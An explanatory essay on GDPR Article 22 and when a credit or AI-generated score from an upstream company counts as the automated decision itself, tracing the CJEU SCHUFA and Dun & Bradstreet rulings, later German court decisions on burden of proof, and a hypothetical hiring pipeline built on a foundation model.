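# When an Upstream Model Output Counts as the Decision Itself

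## Why does it matter which step counts as the decision?

Automated decision-making is the use of computer systems to decide, for example, whether to grant someone a loan, offer them a job interview or rent them a flat. The European Union restricts it through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a personal data law enforceable since May 2018. Its Article 22 in principle prohibits decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person.

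That rule is easy to apply when one organisation collects the data, runs the computer and announces the result. Often, though, one company (upstream) computes a score, meaning a number or grade that predicts or rates something about a person, and another company (downstream) acts on it. If the downstream company nearly always follows the score, either company could plausibly be the one that decided, and their legal duties depend on which one did. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a score can itself be the decision when the recipient draws strongly on it. The Court referred to the score's "determining role". Determinative influence is the degree of influence at which the law treats an upstream output as the decision.

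### Two chains

In Chain A, a person applies to a bank for a loan, and the bank obtains a score from a credit agency. The agency has grouped the applicant with people who have similar characteristics, assuming the applicant will repay, or fail to repay, much as they did. The score is low and the bank refuses the loan.

The SCHUFA case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), began when a lender turned down a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly outlined its method. It would not disclose which elements went into the calculation or how much each weighed, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It added that its contractual partners made the actual decisions.

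A later Austrian case involved a much smaller sum, a mobile phone contract that would have cost 10 euros a month. The operator refused the customer the contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the judgment. The Vienna court that referred the case to the CJEU noticed that the information Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer showed very good credit standing, while the actual profiling had led to the opposite result.

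Chain B is an invented hiring case that involves more companies. It starts with a foundation model, a large model trained for general use, on which many different products run. The company that develops the model and offers it to others is the foundation-model provider. Some providers let anyone download their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The provider in chain B sells access instead. Customers send text to the model over the internet, pay for each use and get text back.

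One of those customers is an application developer, a company that builds a product for a particular use on someone else's foundation model. Its product screens job applicants by putting a CV, a job description and the developer's own instructions into a single prompt, sending this to the model, and turning the reply into a grade from one to ten. The employer that subscribes to the product is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system on people. A recruiter there works through the candidates from the highest grade down and rejects one who got a three.

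A pipeline is a sequence like this, in which automated and human steps use the output of earlier ones. Some pipelines contain an agent, an AI system that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools or other models and acting on the results. An agent in chain B might look up the candidate's former employers, use a second model to check the CV for gaps, and then send the rejection e-mail without waiting for the recruiter.

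The agency in chain A designed its score to predict repayment and sells it for that purpose. The provider in chain B may never have heard of the employer, and its model has thousands of other uses. The candidate was rejected because of a score of three, which depended on the model, the developer's instructions, and perhaps a setting the employer chose.

Data protection law sorts these companies by a different test. A controller determines why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft of amendments to the GDPR, restates this division and leaves the choice of purpose and means to the controller alone. The duties in Article 22 fall on controllers. Other rules reach processors largely through contracts. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *The European Union general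 data protection regulation*, describe protections that follow the data, since a company that uses personal data must vet its service providers and bind them to limits. In chain A, the German court treated the agency and the recipient of the score as two separate controllers in the question it sent to Luxembourg. In chain B, the employer is the obvious candidate for controller, but it is harder to say whether the provider is one too.

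### What Article 22 gives the person

Article 22 applies when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them to a similar degree. Automated processing includes profiling, which is the automated evaluation of things like a person's reliability, economic situation or performance at work. Recital 71, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the GDPR's articles, gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention. These examples resemble chains A and B, except that neither mentions a second company.

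The CJEU reads the article as prohibiting such decisions in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody objects. The article's wording, a "right" not to be subject to such decisions, might otherwise suggest that a person has to invoke it.

A controller may take a solely automated decision only if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or the person has given explicit consent. Tighter limits apply to decisions that draw on sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnic origin or political opinions.

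A controller that relies on the contract or consent exception must still at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a statute instead, the statute must provide the safeguards, and the CJEU held in the SCHUFA case that these must include the same three rights.

The right to an explanation has a less direct source. It appears in Recital 71 but not in Article 22, and recitals only help to interpret the articles. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, the CJEU read the two articles together and found a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the controller actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every computational step satisfies this right, because neither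 is concise and intelligible enough for the person to use. The Court reasoned that people cannot contest a decision if they do not know why it went against them.

With these rights, the candidate in chain B could ask for a recruiter to read the CV personally, point out that the two-year gap was parental leave, have the rejection reconsidered, and learn what lowered the grade to three. The candidate has these rights only if Article 22 applies to some company in the chain.

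The wording of the article may change. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025 (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, 2026). AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a position paper from the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objects that the Commission wants to move away from a general ban and make automated decisions easier. In May 2026, a draft before the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, kept the right not to be subject to such decisions but loosened the contract exception, so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. The governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks on a final text have to wait for the European Parliament's position, which is expected in February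 (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The existing article remains the law until the institutions agree.

### Moving the decision along the chain

Suppose that in chain A only the bank's refusal counts as the decision, and the agency's scoring counts as preparation. The agency must still follow the GDPR's general rules, including those that require a lawful ground for processing and accurate data, but it is not subject to the prohibition in Article 22 or the duty to explain that goes with it. If the bank's system refuses the loan automatically, Article 22 applies to the bank, which then owes the applicant an explanation. The bank generally cannot give one, because it has only the score and the agency knows the weightings. The applicant may therefore be unable to get the reasons from either company. The CJEU called this a "lacuna in legal protection".

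If a bank employee at the end of the chain studies the file and reaches an independent view, the refusal is not solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. The law is meant to work this way, and Hoofnagle and colleagues see in the GDPR a clear policy preference for keeping humans in the loop. But if only the last step can count as the decision, the bank has an incentive to put an employee there whether or not they assess the case. The applicant's rights would then depend on how attentive that employee was, which the applicant cannot observe.

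If only the score counts as the decision, the agency needs one of the three exceptions before it may score anyone in these circumstances, and it has to provide the safeguards and the explanation itself. The German court in OQ's case could identify only one national provision that might authorise SCHUFA's business of scoring, and it had serious doubts that the provision was compatible with EU law. The CJEU observed that if the provision was incompatible, SCHUFA would be acting without a legal basis and in breach of the prohibition.

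The applicant gains a great deal from this arrangement because the agency, which knows the reasons, now has to give them. But the agency cannot grant the loan. If the bank had no duties under Article 22, an applicant who got a faulty score corrected would have no right under that article to make the bank reconsider.

Counting both steps as decisions closes that gap. The agency is responsible for the score, and the bank is responsible for the refusal, provided the refusal itself meets the three conditions. But both companies then need an exception and a procedure for objections for the same loan, and each may be tempted to send the applicant to the other. The SCHUFA judgment treats the score as a decision in itself and does not rule out that the bank's refusal is another.

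The same exercise gives messier results in chain B. If the employer's rejection is the only decision, the candidate must ask the employer, which sees a grade and perhaps a sentence of justification. If the grade counts, the candidate must ask the application developer, which wrote the instructions and chose the scale. If the foundation model's reply counts and its provider is a controller, the provider would need an exception for such replies and would owe explanations to candidates it has no dealings with. When the CJEU worried about a gap in protection, it assumed that one upstream company held the missing information. In chain B, the employer knows what it did with the grade, the developer knows the instructions, and the provider knows how it trained the model, so whichever step counts as the decision, one of them will have to get part of the explanation from another.

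### Three meanings of "responsible"

Being "responsible" for the refusal or the rejection can mean at least three things, and a party can easily be responsible in one sense but not in another.

One consequence is that a controller has legal duties before anything goes wrong, and even if nothing ever does. It must have a lawful basis, provide safeguards, give information and, under the GDPR's accountability principle, be able to demonstrate that it complies. Much of the GDPR works this way. Hoofnagle and colleagues describe the regulation as an attempt to answer questions about information "ex ante" (beforehand).

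The GDPR deals with compensation for harm separately, in Article 82. In the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, the CJEU lists the right to compensation apart from the right of access, as one of the rights that access helps a person to pursue. A claim for compensation requires damage and a connection between that damage and a breach of the rules.

The remaining sense is blame, which depends on what someone knew, intended and could reasonably have done differently. It applies to individuals as much as to companies. A recruiter in chain B who notices that the product has confused two candidates, and rejects the wrong one anyway to save time, is to blame, but is not the controller and owes the candidate no explanation under the GDPR. An agency whose scores are lawful, accurate and well explained has a full set of duties, but it owes no damages and is not to blame when a bank turns someone down. The law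 can also make companies pay for harm that was nobody's fault.

The SCHUFA ruling concerns duties that apply before any harm occurs. OQ had asked the data protection authority of the state of Hesse to order SCHUFA to grant her access and erasure. The authority refused in June 2020, and she challenged that refusal in court without seeking damages. The CJEU told the German court that scoring of this kind falls under Article 22 when the recipient draws strongly on the result, and is therefore prohibited unless an exception applies and the safeguards are in place. It did not say that SCHUFA had caused OQ a loss or had behaved badly. A company that breaches Article 22 may later face a claim for compensation under Article 82, but the claimant would still have to prove the damage and its cause.

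## How did the Court of Justice conclude that a score is a decision?

For years, German credit agencies had good legal grounds for saying that they made no decisions. In January 2014 the German Federal Court of Justice held that credit scoring fell outside the right of access in the directive that preceded the GDPR. According to the Centre for Information Policy Leadership's *Decoding Responsibility in the Era of Automated Decisions* (2024), the court reasoned that the automated steps only prepared data for a person who then decided, and that the formulas were trade secrets. Companies applied much the same idea to the GDPR. Noguera (2024), in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, writes that the usual understanding before the SCHUFA ruling was that Article 22 did not apply if a human took the last step, even if that person relied heavily on an automated score.

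Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, had already shown how badly Article 22 fits processes with several stages. They raised five complications. A bank might have staff review most applications and let software decide the rest, so some people get no human attention even though the process as a whole has plenty. The GDPR does not make clear where in a chain of steps the decision occurs. It is also unclear whether a significant effect must occur for the particular person or only be possible. An early automated step can close off outcomes before any human looks, and focusing on the final step draws attention away from the earlier ones. Binns and Veale doubted that courts could find clear, fair and consistent interpretations for many realistic cases. Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed their article for Jotwell in 2022, linked the gap in protection to the SCHUFA case, then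 pending in Luxembourg.

### What the Wiesbaden court found

OQ's score was 85.96 per cent, according to Nathan Genicot in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). After SCHUFA declined to give her the details behind the score, she complained to the Hesse data protection authority in October 2018. The authority found no proof that SCHUFA had breached the German statute on scoring, and OQ challenged that finding in the administrative court in Wiesbaden. In October 2021 the court asked the CJEU whether computing a score is itself an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it in deciding about a contract.

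In this kind of procedure, the CJEU interprets EU law and the national court establishes the facts, so everything the CJEU knew about lending practice came from the Wiesbaden court. *Conclusions de l'avocat général* (Pikamäe, 2023) quotes those findings at length. It is the non-binding Opinion in which Advocate General Priit Pikamäe proposed an answer before the judges decided. The Wiesbaden court had told the CJEU that a human at the bank could in principle still intervene, and that a bank might turn down someone with an adequate score because they lacked collateral or because it doubted the investment. With consumer loans, though, an inadequate score led to refusal in almost all cases, even if the investment otherwise looked profitable. The Wiesbaden court added that data protection authorities had seen the same pattern in their supervisory work.

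The Court gave no figure for "almost all" and did not establish how the lender had handled OQ's own application. Noguera writes that a bank employee made the final decision, but the Court did not record this.

### From three conditions to a "determining role"

The central reasoning in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) takes up eight short paragraphs. Paragraph 43 lists the three conditions of Article 22, and the paragraphs after it discuss them one by one.

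The GDPR does not define "decision", so in paragraphs 44 to 46 the judges inferred a broad meaning from the surrounding text. Article 22 covers acts that significantly affect a person as well as acts with legal effects, and under Recital 71 a decision "may include a measure". They concluded that the concept is broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. The Hesse authority had drawn an analogy with the formal decisions of EU institutions, which the EU treaties define as binding acts. Pikamäe rejected the comparison because it had no basis in the GDPR and because a private bank's acts can also seriously limit a person's freedom.

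In paragraph 47, the judges treated the condition that a decision be based "solely" on automated processing as met, without mentioning the bank. SCHUFA's scoring meets the GDPR's definition of profiling, which nobody disputed, and the Wiesbaden court had described the scoring as automated in its question.

The Court discussed the bank's role in paragraph 48, when it considered the score's effects. It relied on the wording of the question, in which the recipient draws strongly on the score, and on the Wiesbaden court's finding about refusals. It concluded in paragraph 49 that the score affects the person at least significantly, and in paragraph 50 that computing a score is itself a decision where the score "plays a determining role in the granting of credit".

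The phrase "determining role" appears only there. The formal answer at the end of the judgment uses "draws strongly", which in English sounds like a lower threshold. The judges probably did not mean to set two thresholds, and the difference may come partly from translation. In the French text of the Wiesbaden question, which Pikamäe reproduces, the bank bases its decision on the score "de manière déterminante" (in a determining way).

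Genicot finds it odd that the judges, when dealing with effects, asked whether the score determines the outcome for the applicant, since that question seems to belong under "decision". The placement matters because, if almost any calculated result can be a decision and "solely" concerns only how the scorer works, reliance is the only condition left that separates scores covered by Article 22 from those that are not.

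### The gap in protection

The judges then tested their reading against the purpose of Article 22, which is to protect people from the particular risks of automated processing. They reasoned that, with three parties involved, treating the score as only preparation would risk circumvention of Article 22 and a gap in protection (paragraph 61). The scoring would escape the safeguards even though it is automated and significantly affects people (paragraph 62). The agency would also not have to explain the score, and the bank generally could not explain it (paragraph 63).

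Pikamäe gave a longer list of reasons. A bank that does not know how the agency reached a score cannot review it when an applicant objects. If the underlying data are wrong or unlawfully held, usually only the agency can correct or erase them. Many banks may use the same score, so a claim against the agency deals with the problem at its source. He also thought it unfair that applicants should suffer because a bank had chosen to delegate part of its work.

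A commentary on the Swiss site datenrecht.ch, written after the Opinion and before the judgment, denies that there is any gap. It argues that a bank that takes an automated decision must explain it, and that Article 15 contains no exception for companies that find this impossible. The bank must therefore get the information from the agency, and the threat of a fine gives it a good reason to secure access by contract. Rights to correction and erasure already apply to the agency, whoever takes the decision.

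The contractual solution answers paragraph 63 well, where the judges described what banks usually know and did not consider what the law could make them find out. It answers the worry about circumvention less well, because it depends on the bank having a duty to explain. If a bank can escape Article 22 by having an employee glance at each file, it owes no explanation under these rules and has no reason to demand one from the agency.

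The gap also depends on a disputed reading of Article 15(1)(h). The provision grants information about the logic of automated decisions under Article 22 "at least in those cases", which might mean that it applies in other cases too. The German law firm Schürmann Rosenthal Dreyer (2024) notes the dispute in slides on the judgment and reports that the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU data protection authorities, extends the right to every case of profiling. If the Board is right, SCHUFA owed OQ an explanation of its logic whether or not its score was a decision. The prohibition and the right to human intervention would still have depended on Article 22, but the lack of an explanation would not have been a reason to read "decision" broadly.

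The gap alone does not justify the result, because it would also exist if banks gave scores little weight. If a lender treats the score as one of ten factors that an employee weighs, the agency has taken no automated decision. The lender does not know the formula, so an applicant who wants to know how the agency calculated the score is no better off than OQ. If missing information were enough to make a score a decision, every score that one company passes to another would be a decision.

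In paragraph 62, the Court tied the score's significant effect to how strongly the recipient draws on it. In paragraph 51, it presented the arguments from context and purpose as support for a conclusion it had already reached. The gap in legal protection helps to explain why the law should cover an upstream score when the recipient relies on it heavily, but the gap does not make a score a decision without that reliance.

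Genicot suggests treating all credit agency scores as decisions, however they are used. He points to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose scores to consumers for a reasonable fee, together with the key factors that lowered them, regardless of how the scores are later used. But that rule is a duty to disclose, whereas Article 22 is a prohibition with exceptions, so under his proposal an agency would need an exception even for scores that lenders barely consult. Such scores would also be unlikely to meet the condition of a significant effect. If the problem is missing information, a general duty to disclose would fix it with less disruption.

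### Whose automation counts

In paragraph 47 the judges asked whether software alone had produced the score, not whether software alone had produced the refusal. Critics of a broad reading of "decision" object that this makes "solely" redundant, because human involvement at the bank can no longer take the process outside Article 22.

Davis and Schwemer (2023), in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, answered that objection some months before the judgment. On their reading, a decision with human input stays outside Article 22, but a separate, fully automated decision may come before it. They recall that the European Commission, when it proposed the predecessor of Article 22 in 1992, warned that people might attach too much weight to a machine's apparently objective result and so give up their own responsibility. A rule based only on the last human step would not address that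 danger.

Davis and Schwemer also see a practical advantage in treating the automated score as a decision. Official guidelines require any human review to be meaningful, which means that someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome must carry it out. Davis and Schwemer find this standard vague and without a basis in the text. If the score can be a decision, they argue, nobody has to measure how meaningful the review was, and one asks instead how much the score affected the person.

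The word "solely" still matters under this reply, because a score that an analyst adjusts by hand would presumably fall outside the article. The promised simplification is harder to accept. Determining whether a bank draws strongly on a score requires finding out what its employees do with the score, how often they depart from it and whether they could. These are the same questions that arise under the guidelines on meaningful review, except that they are now asked to assess the score's effects.

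Pikamäe had tried to apply the word "solely" to the bank's part in the process as well. He agreed that nothing suggested a human had shaped SCHUFA's scores, but he also thought the wording of Article 22 limited how it could be interpreted. In his view, the automated processing had to remain the only element that justified the bank's treatment of the applicant. Humans could take part, provided they could not alter the causal link between the score and the outcome. In effect, the agency had to take the final decision for the bank, and the bank's internal rules and practices generally had to leave it no room for manoeuvre.

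Pikamäe's proposed answer therefore required the bank to rely on the score as a matter of consistent practice. The judges dropped that phrase, and their reasoning contains nothing like his "no room for manoeuvre". A bank whose staff may override a score, and sometimes do, would probably fail his test but might still meet the judgment's test of drawing strongly on the score.

Pikamäe's stricter version requires a decision to be binding, which distinguishes it from a recommendation. The commentary on datenrecht.ch raises the question of where a credit score would get its binding force. The Wiesbaden court had acknowledged that a human could still intervene and that the bank was not supposed to rely on the score alone. Pikamäe inferred from the near-automatic refusals that the bank's own act was a formality, so for him the score was binding in practice, though not in law.

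### A finding nobody tested

The CJEU accepted the Wiesbaden court's description of lending practice without examining it, as is normal in a preliminary ruling. Pikamäe expressly wanted the national court to establish how far scores bind banks. The CJEU therefore never found, on evidence, that SCHUFA's scores determine loans. It held that a score is a decision if the recipient draws strongly on it.

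The judges also did not separate the description's two parts, the effect of a low score and the effect of an adequate one. A hypothetical bank might have 100 applicants. Twenty have inadequate scores, and the bank refuses 19 of them. Eighty have adequate scores, and the bank lends to 60 and refuses 20 for other reasons. These numbers fit everything the Wiesbaden court reported. A low score almost always leads to refusal, but an adequate score does not guarantee a loan, and more than half of the 39 refusals go to people with adequate scores.

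The judgment does not resolve whether the score of someone in that second group is also a decision. The formal answer refers to the score as such, whether high or low, which suggests that it is, but the reasoning in paragraph 48 concerns only insufficient scores. Binns and Veale raised this complication about possible and actual effects. A person who passed the scoring and was then refused for lack of collateral may still want to know how the agency rated them, but the score was not the reason for the refusal.

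The 19 refusals are also weaker evidence than they look. The bank might have refused some of those applicants anyway because its own records showed missed payments. A close match between scores and outcomes could mean that the scores strongly influenced the bank, or that the two companies reached the same view from similar data.

### A status that depends on the customers

If a score's status as a decision depends on how much the customer relies on it, the agency's legal position depends on conduct it does not control. Genicot notes that the same score could be a decision when one bank uses it as the only criterion but not when another treats it as one factor among several. Employers and insurers may use it as well. Yet the agency has to inform people about automated decision-making before it processes their data, so it would need to know in advance how its customers will use the score. The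 commentary on datenrecht.ch objects more sharply that the agency faces duties backed by penalties because of a bank's internal rules, which the agency will often not know.

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank within the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth funded by the firm and more than 85 member companies, argues the industry's case. It argues that financial regulators do not let banks outsource their responsibilities, and that contracts for credit scores typically bar lenders from deciding on the score alone. Sometimes the lender sets the risk parameters that the scoring company applies, or buys scores from several companies, which makes it less plausible to call any one of those companies the decision-maker. The Centre fears that a broad reading of the ruling would also cover identity checks and fraud detection, and that lenders who lost access to good scores would rely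 on their own, more limited data, take longer and lend less, particularly to people who most need credit. It wants courts to confine the ruling to credit scoring on similar facts.

The argument about customised scores is serious, because a bank that sets the parameters has shaped the output, and "SCHUFA decided" would poorly describe what happened. The argument from contracts is weaker, because a clause that forbids a lender to rely on the score alone is evidence of what the parties promised, while the Wiesbaden court had described what lenders did. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership also writes that it is not uncommon for lenders to refuse credit, as a first response, solely because of a low score. The predicted fall in lending depends on agencies withdrawing or restricting their scores, but they could instead rely on an exception in Article 22 and explain their results.

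Agencies also have more control than the objection suggests, because they choose their customers and write the contracts. An agency could require lenders to report how often they depart from its scores, or it could treat every score it sells for consumer lending as a decision and provide the safeguards. The second option costs more but removes the uncertainty about which scores count as decisions. Neither option helps much when others use a score in ways the agency did not foresee, which is the case that worries Genicot.

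The defenders argue from the position of the person who is refused. Pikamäe called it excessive formalism to ignore the score merely because the bank formally takes the decision. He argued that when a bank gives the score paramount importance, the applicant has already been disadvantaged at the scoring stage, and the bank only applies the result. A bad score can also restrict or stigmatise people by itself. Genicot has doubts about how the test will work, but he welcomes the judgment because it gives Article 22 real scope and recognises that scoring someone is very often a decision about them.

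A further objection, from the commentary on datenrecht.ch, is that treating the agency's score, rather than the bank's refusal, as the decision could create the gap that Pikamäe wanted to close, because an applicant could then contest the score but not the refusal. The judges did not adopt that reading, since in paragraph 63 they considered that the bank's act might also meet the conditions. The objection still holds where a bank employee makes a genuine decision at the end.

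### What the scorer then has to explain

The SCHUFA judgment settled that an agency in this position must explain its scoring, but not how much it must reveal. In Pikamäe's view, the agency had to give a sufficiently detailed account of the method and of the reasons for the particular result, including the factors and their relative importance at an aggregate level, but did not have to disclose the algorithm. The judges did not answer this question until the Austrian case about the mobile phone contract, which the CJEU had suspended pending its decision in SCHUFA.

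The customer, CK, already had a final ruling from October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had told her too little. The company had said that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It added nothing after the ruling, and the Vienna authority responsible for enforcement considered that enough. CK went back to court, where the judges appointed an expert to work out what the company had to hand over. The expert's list was long:

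- the personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value
- a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union set a general standard instead of adopting the expert's list. The controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used, even if the system is complicated.

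For profiling like CK's, the judges suggested that one explanation a national court could accept is telling the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, an agency might tell an applicant that the same profile with a longer period at one address would have scored ten points higher. Such a statement is short, gives the applicant something to dispute, and does not expose the formula.

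The word "actually" mattered in CK's case because the favourable information she received did not appear to match the profile that the operator used. If the Vienna court confirmed the mismatch, the company would have to give her access to the real profile and explain how it had arrived at a different result. That explanation would have to describe the calculation that lost her the contract.

Trade secrets can limit what the person sees, but the company cannot decide that alone. It must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests case by case. The same applies to data about other people, such as the comparison scores on the expert's list. The judges also ruled out applying an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret. SCHUFA's answer to OQ, that the elements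 of the calculation and their weights were secret, would no longer be enough to settle whether OQ could see them.

The judges assumed that Dun & Bradstreet's assessment was an automated decision and did not examine how strongly the phone operator had relied on it. Their example of a useful explanation concerns a change in the profiling result. But CK wanted a phone contract, and whether ten more points would have secured one depends on the operator's threshold. If only the operator knows that threshold, she cannot find out from the scorer whether those points would have been enough, however complete its explanation.

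## How heavy must reliance be, and who has to prove it?

The CJEU left national courts to establish whether a score had played a determining role. The Wiesbaden court had referred the question to the CJEU, but about two years after the SCHUFA judgment, PayTechLaw's review of the German rulings, *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, still listed that court's final judgment as outstanding. By then other German courts had faced the issue, because people were suing SCHUFA for explanations, damages and orders to stop the scoring.

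These claimants usually knew that SCHUFA had sent a score to some company, and a few could show that the company had then turned them down. They could not see what the company had done with the score. The bank or shop held that evidence, and according to PayTechLaw the claimants had sued only SCHUFA. A court that required a lot of proof could therefore dismiss a claim without deciding how much influence a score must have to count as the decision.

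### Abstract risk or concrete proof

The three best-known early rulings came from regional courts (Landgerichte), where larger civil claims begin in Germany. The Leipzig court applied the least demanding test. In May 2024 it read the CJEU as requiring only an abstract risk that a score would determine another party's decision, and it prohibited SCHUFA from calculating and forwarding scores automatically. On that reading, a claimant would not need to have applied for anything.

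The Bamberg court had more evidence in March 2025, because the claimant had submitted letters from banks. It inferred from those letters and the commercial use of the score that the score was clearly a determining criterion, though it need not be the only one. It barred SCHUFA from producing and passing on the claimant's score by solely automated means and awarded 1,000 euros in damages.

A month later, the Bayreuth court made the same idea a rule of evidence. According to the headnote of LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a court may presume that a score significantly influenced a company's decision if the company pays for the agency's services, unless the agency rebuts this. The claimant had also documented specific loan refusals, some of which mentioned the score. The court observed that in highly automated mass business, it would be very unusual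 for a bad SCHUFA result not to lead to a refusal, although other factors may matter more for large loans. It found that SCHUFA had not rebutted the presumption and awarded the claimant 3,000 euros for several violations. SCHUFA announced appeals against all three rulings.

Payment is a weak basis for the presumption. Suppose a score costs a lender one euro and changes its decision on one application in 200, each time avoiding a loss of 2,000 euros. The score then saves an average of ten euros per application, so it is worth buying even though it makes no difference to the other 199 applicants. Buyers also pay for every score SCHUFA sells, whether or not it determines a decision, so payment cannot show which scores do. The court's remark about mass business is better evidence, because it concerns what lenders do with a bad result.

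The higher regional courts (Oberlandesgerichte), which hear the appeals, mostly ruled the other way. The courts in Munich (February 2025) and Nuremberg (June 2025) required specific, substantiated proof that the score had determined the individual decision. They noted that the CJEU had laid down no general presumption, and they relied on provisions of the civil code and the Banking Act that require lenders to consider income, assets and other factors. Courts taking this view added that a score is not a decision if the recipient gets it as one criterion among several and keeps real room for judgement. The claimants lost because their submissions were too general.

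The strict courts read the SCHUFA judgment accurately, since the CJEU had not found that every recipient draws strongly on a score. But they demanded proof that was close to impossible to get, because a claimant who could describe how the bank weighed the score would already have much of the information the lawsuit was meant to produce. The courts' argument from the lending rules is also weaker than it looks. PayTechLaw notes that the wording leaves lenders discretion over how much weight to give the other factors, and that lawyers dispute the point particularly for very small loans and "buy now, pay later" offers.

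The Higher Regional Court of Dresden disagreed with other courts. In October 2025, it ordered SCHUFA to explain more about its scores and considered it irrelevant whether the score had affected the person. SCHUFA appealed, and the dispute reached the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

### The judgments of 21 October 2026

The Federal Court of Justice decided four cases together (I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25). *SCHUFA-Score* (Bergmann, 2026) reports that a fifth had ended in a settlement. The legal reasoning in the four judgments is almost word for word the same, according to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026). The judgments differ in the claimants' letters, scores and banks.

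All four claimants had received a letter from SCHUFA in 2023. It listed the data SCHUFA held and every score it had sent to customers in the previous twelve months. For each score, it rated several "data types", such as past payment defaults, recent credit activity, length of credit history and sometimes address data. It also gave a "base score".

*Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that the claimant in the lead case, I ZR 227/25, had a base score of 20.22 per cent. SCHUFA's estimates of the probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 per cent on enquiries from the same bank, and the letter did not explain why. The regional court in Chemnitz dismissed his request for an explanation. On appeal, the Dresden court ordered SCHUFA to disclose how it weighed the criteria that influenced the score "most strongly" and to explain the score's informative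 value, but did not require it to reveal the algorithm.

The Federal Court of Justice set this order aside and sent the case back to Dresden. It used the CJEU's three conditions and held that SCHUFA's scoring met two of them. The court reasoned that calculating the score is already a decision, even before SCHUFA sends it to anyone, and that the statistical procedure is profiling. SCHUFA therefore can no longer succeed at this stage by arguing that scoring only prepares a human decision, an argument the same court had accepted in 2014.

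The Dresden order failed on the remaining condition, a legal or similarly significant effect. The Federal Court of Justice held that a score significantly affects someone only if a third party relies on it to a decisive degree when deciding whether to enter into, perform or end a contract. The Dresden court had not established that anyone had relied on the claimants' scores in this way. The requirement may exclude the base score altogether, because SCHUFA says it calculates that score only for the person's own information and never passes it on. The Dresden court now has to check this claim.

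Whether Article 22 covers the calculation of a score can depend on what happens afterwards. Suppose SCHUFA calculates a score on Monday and sends it to a phone company. Article 22 covers that calculation if the company refuses the customer on Tuesday because of the score, but not if the customer withdraws the application before anyone looks at the score. This causes little trouble when people ask for an explanation, since they ask afterwards. The prohibition is harder to apply, because an agency has to obey it before calculating anything, when it can't yet know how the score will be used. The four cases concerned only access to information, so the court did not have to say how an agency should deal with this problem.

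### The presumption

On proof, the Federal Court of Justice sided largely with the claimants. The burden of showing a significant effect lies with them in principle, but two facts are enough to raise a presumption in their favour:

- the agency sent a score to a company
- that company, or one affiliated with it, took an adverse decision at around the same time while negotiating or performing a contract

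A court then presumes that the company's decision was largely due to the score, and the agency has to undermine that presumption. Pfitzer reports that the judges expressly departed from the stricter approach of six appeal courts: Munich, Nuremberg, Hamm, Stuttgart, Brandenburg and the Kammergericht in Berlin.

The judges also rejected an argument based on banks' duty under the Banking Act to check creditworthiness themselves. That duty does not show how much weight the score has in practice. A bank can look at an applicant's payslips, as the law requires, and still refuse everyone below a certain score. The argument also does not apply to phone contracts, because the Act regulates banks and other financial firms.

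Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, calls this the "lightning and thunder" rule because when a refusal follows a SCHUFA score, the court presumes that the score caused it. She writes that this reverses the burden of proof, which slightly overstates the effect. In German civil procedure, a party that bears the burden of proof loses if the judge remains unsure, but SCHUFA only has to undermine a factual presumption. It can do so without proving that its score was unimportant, by showing that a different explanation is a serious possibility. The claimant then has to prove in the ordinary way that the score caused the refusal.

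The presumption resembles the one from Bayreuth but starts from different facts. A company pays the same for a score whether or not the applicant gets the loan, but only some people receive an adverse decision soon after being scored. They can usually document it from their own letters and e-mails.

The presumption is still weak evidence of cause. The invented bank with 100 applicants refused 19 people with inadequate scores and 20 with adequate ones. As Pfitzer describes the presumption, it does not depend on the score having been low, so all 39 could invoke it. It would be wrong for the 20 with adequate scores, and right for the other 19 only if the bank had no independent reason to refuse them. At this bank, the presumption would therefore be right less than half the time.

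The court based the presumption on the principle of effectiveness, under which people must be able to enforce their EU rights in practice, so its justification does not depend on such odds. Three parties are involved and none has all the information, so without the presumption a person could have a right to an explanation and never be able to use it. The agency can find out what happened more easily because it has a contract with the bank and can ask, and the presumption gives it a reason to do so.

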